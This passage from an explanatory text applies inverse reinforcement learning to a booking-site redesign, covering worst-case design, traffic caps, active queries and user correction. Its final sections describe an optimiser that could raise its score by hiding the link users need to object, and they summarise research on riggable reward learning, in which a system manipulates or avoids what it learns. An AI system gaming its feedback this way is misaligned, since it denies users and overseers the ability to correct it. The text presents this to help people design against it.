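These intervals assume that people follow the soft-optimal policy and that the analyst knows the discount factor. If a redesign changes the transition function, log π is no longer a safe substitute for the reward, and the analyst has to add an assumption, such as a known value for leaving the site. The interval doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong. For the deal-finder, the value is 1.5 − 5c, so a designer who thinks c is between 0 and 0.5 can say only that the value is between −1 and 1.5. More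 data from the old layout won't narrow that range.

### Designing for more than one possible reward

A cautious designer can choose the design with the smallest worst-case loss instead of the best average. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that clicks don't reduce a visitor's reward and a 10 per cent chance that each click reduces it by 0.5 units. On average, the deal-finder is worth 1.25 units and sorting is worth 1. But the deal-finder could leave visitors 2 units worse off than sorting, while sorting could leave them at most 0.5 units worse off than the deal-finder. The cautious designer therefore chooses sorting, which gives each visitor 0.25 units less on average.

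Worst-case design can be too cautious. If the designer allows every reward that fits the log, including those with very large potential shaping, almost any change to where a button leads could be disastrous under one of them, so the only acceptable site would be the present one. Worst-case design is therefore useful only after the analyst has ruled out implausible rewards, and it offers no protection if the true reward was one of those ruled out.

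### Staying close to the logged system

Another safeguard is to limit how far a redesign can move visitors towards pages that few people have used. ISO does this by penalising large changes to the transition function. On the booking site, the designer could cap the deals page at ten times its present traffic, which would be 1 per cent of all visitors. If the page's true value is −3 and visitors would otherwise have stayed where the value is zero, the average loss across all visitors is 0.03, instead of 3 if everyone were sent there.

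The limit reduces the benefit by the same proportion. If the page really were worth 5, the site would gain 0.05 per visitor at first rather than 5. But the extra visits would provide evidence about the page, so the designer could raise the limit in stages if visitors came back and said they liked it. Limiting traffic works best when the designer can measure the result, since collecting more of the same misleading clicks wouldn't correct the estimate.

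### Asking where the answer matters

The designer can often learn more from a well-chosen question than from thousands of ordinary sessions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to choose such questions. A robot that has learned from demonstrations asks for help where the answer should most reduce the possible loss from its policy. Uncertainty that wouldn't affect the policy matters less. If the designer of a booking site plans to change only the number of clicks, there is no urgent need to find out whether visitors want to be near the station.

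For the deal-finder, it would be useful to know whether visitors would make six more clicks than sorting takes to save another £10. That trade is worth 0.5 if clicks carry no penalty and −2 if each carries a penalty of 0.5. A small trial would be better evidence than asking visitors, who may misjudge how much effort they will put up with.

Suppose the designer offers visitors a choice between the deal-finder and the first offer. About 82 per cent will take the deal-finder if clicks carry no penalty, and 27 per cent will if each click carries a penalty of 0.5. With ten visitors, the designer could conclude that there is no penalty if at least six take the deal-finder, and that there is one otherwise. This rule would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time, whichever reward is correct. The layout with one extra click needed about 190 visitors because the predictions from the two rewards were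 so similar there.

The trial can also reduce visitors' reward. If each click reduces reward by 0.5 and choosing the deal-finder is a mistake, ten visitors would lose about 2.7 units in total. Sending 1,000 visitors through the deal-finder instead of through sorting would lose 2,000 units. The trial still depends on the two candidate values of c being roughly right. If the result is close to half, c is probably somewhere in between, and the designer will need more visitors.

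### Letting users refuse or correct a change

Visitors know things about their own goals that the designer doesn't, so the site can let them switch from the new version, which uses the deal-finder, back to the old one, which takes them through sorting. The choice of default then matters. Suppose 80 per cent of visitors notice the link to the other version and choose whichever is better for them, while the rest stay with the default.

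| Design | If clicks are free | If each click costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| New version only | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| New version by default, with a link back | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Old version by default, with a link to the new one | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Compared with making the new version the default, making it optional is worse by 0.1 per visitor if the redesign is good and better by 0.4 if it is bad. It also protects people who overlook the link. The calculation assumes that visitors who notice the link can tell which version suits them, which is less likely when the harm appears only later, as with a bad hotel or a site that is hard to stop using.

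The designer can treat a user's return to the old version as a correction and use it to update the reward, but this creates a problem if the system also controls how easy it is to object. A site that counts few corrections as success could improve its score by hiding the link to the old version. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that a system that learns a reward while optimising it may manipulate what it learns, avoid learning, or choose actions that are worse under every relevant reward.

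"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proposes two conditions for a reward-learning process. The process is "unriggable" if the system can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to optimise. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the world. A site would break the first condition if it could choose whether to ask "Do you want the best deal?" or "Do you want to spend longer searching?" based on which answer would be easier to satisfy.

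On the booking site, the designer could fix the wording of the question and the position of the link before the optimisation starts, and prevent the optimiser from changing either. This excludes some designs that would have scored well, including a few that might have been harmless. But if visitors stop using the link, the designer can at least rule out that the optimiser has hidden it.
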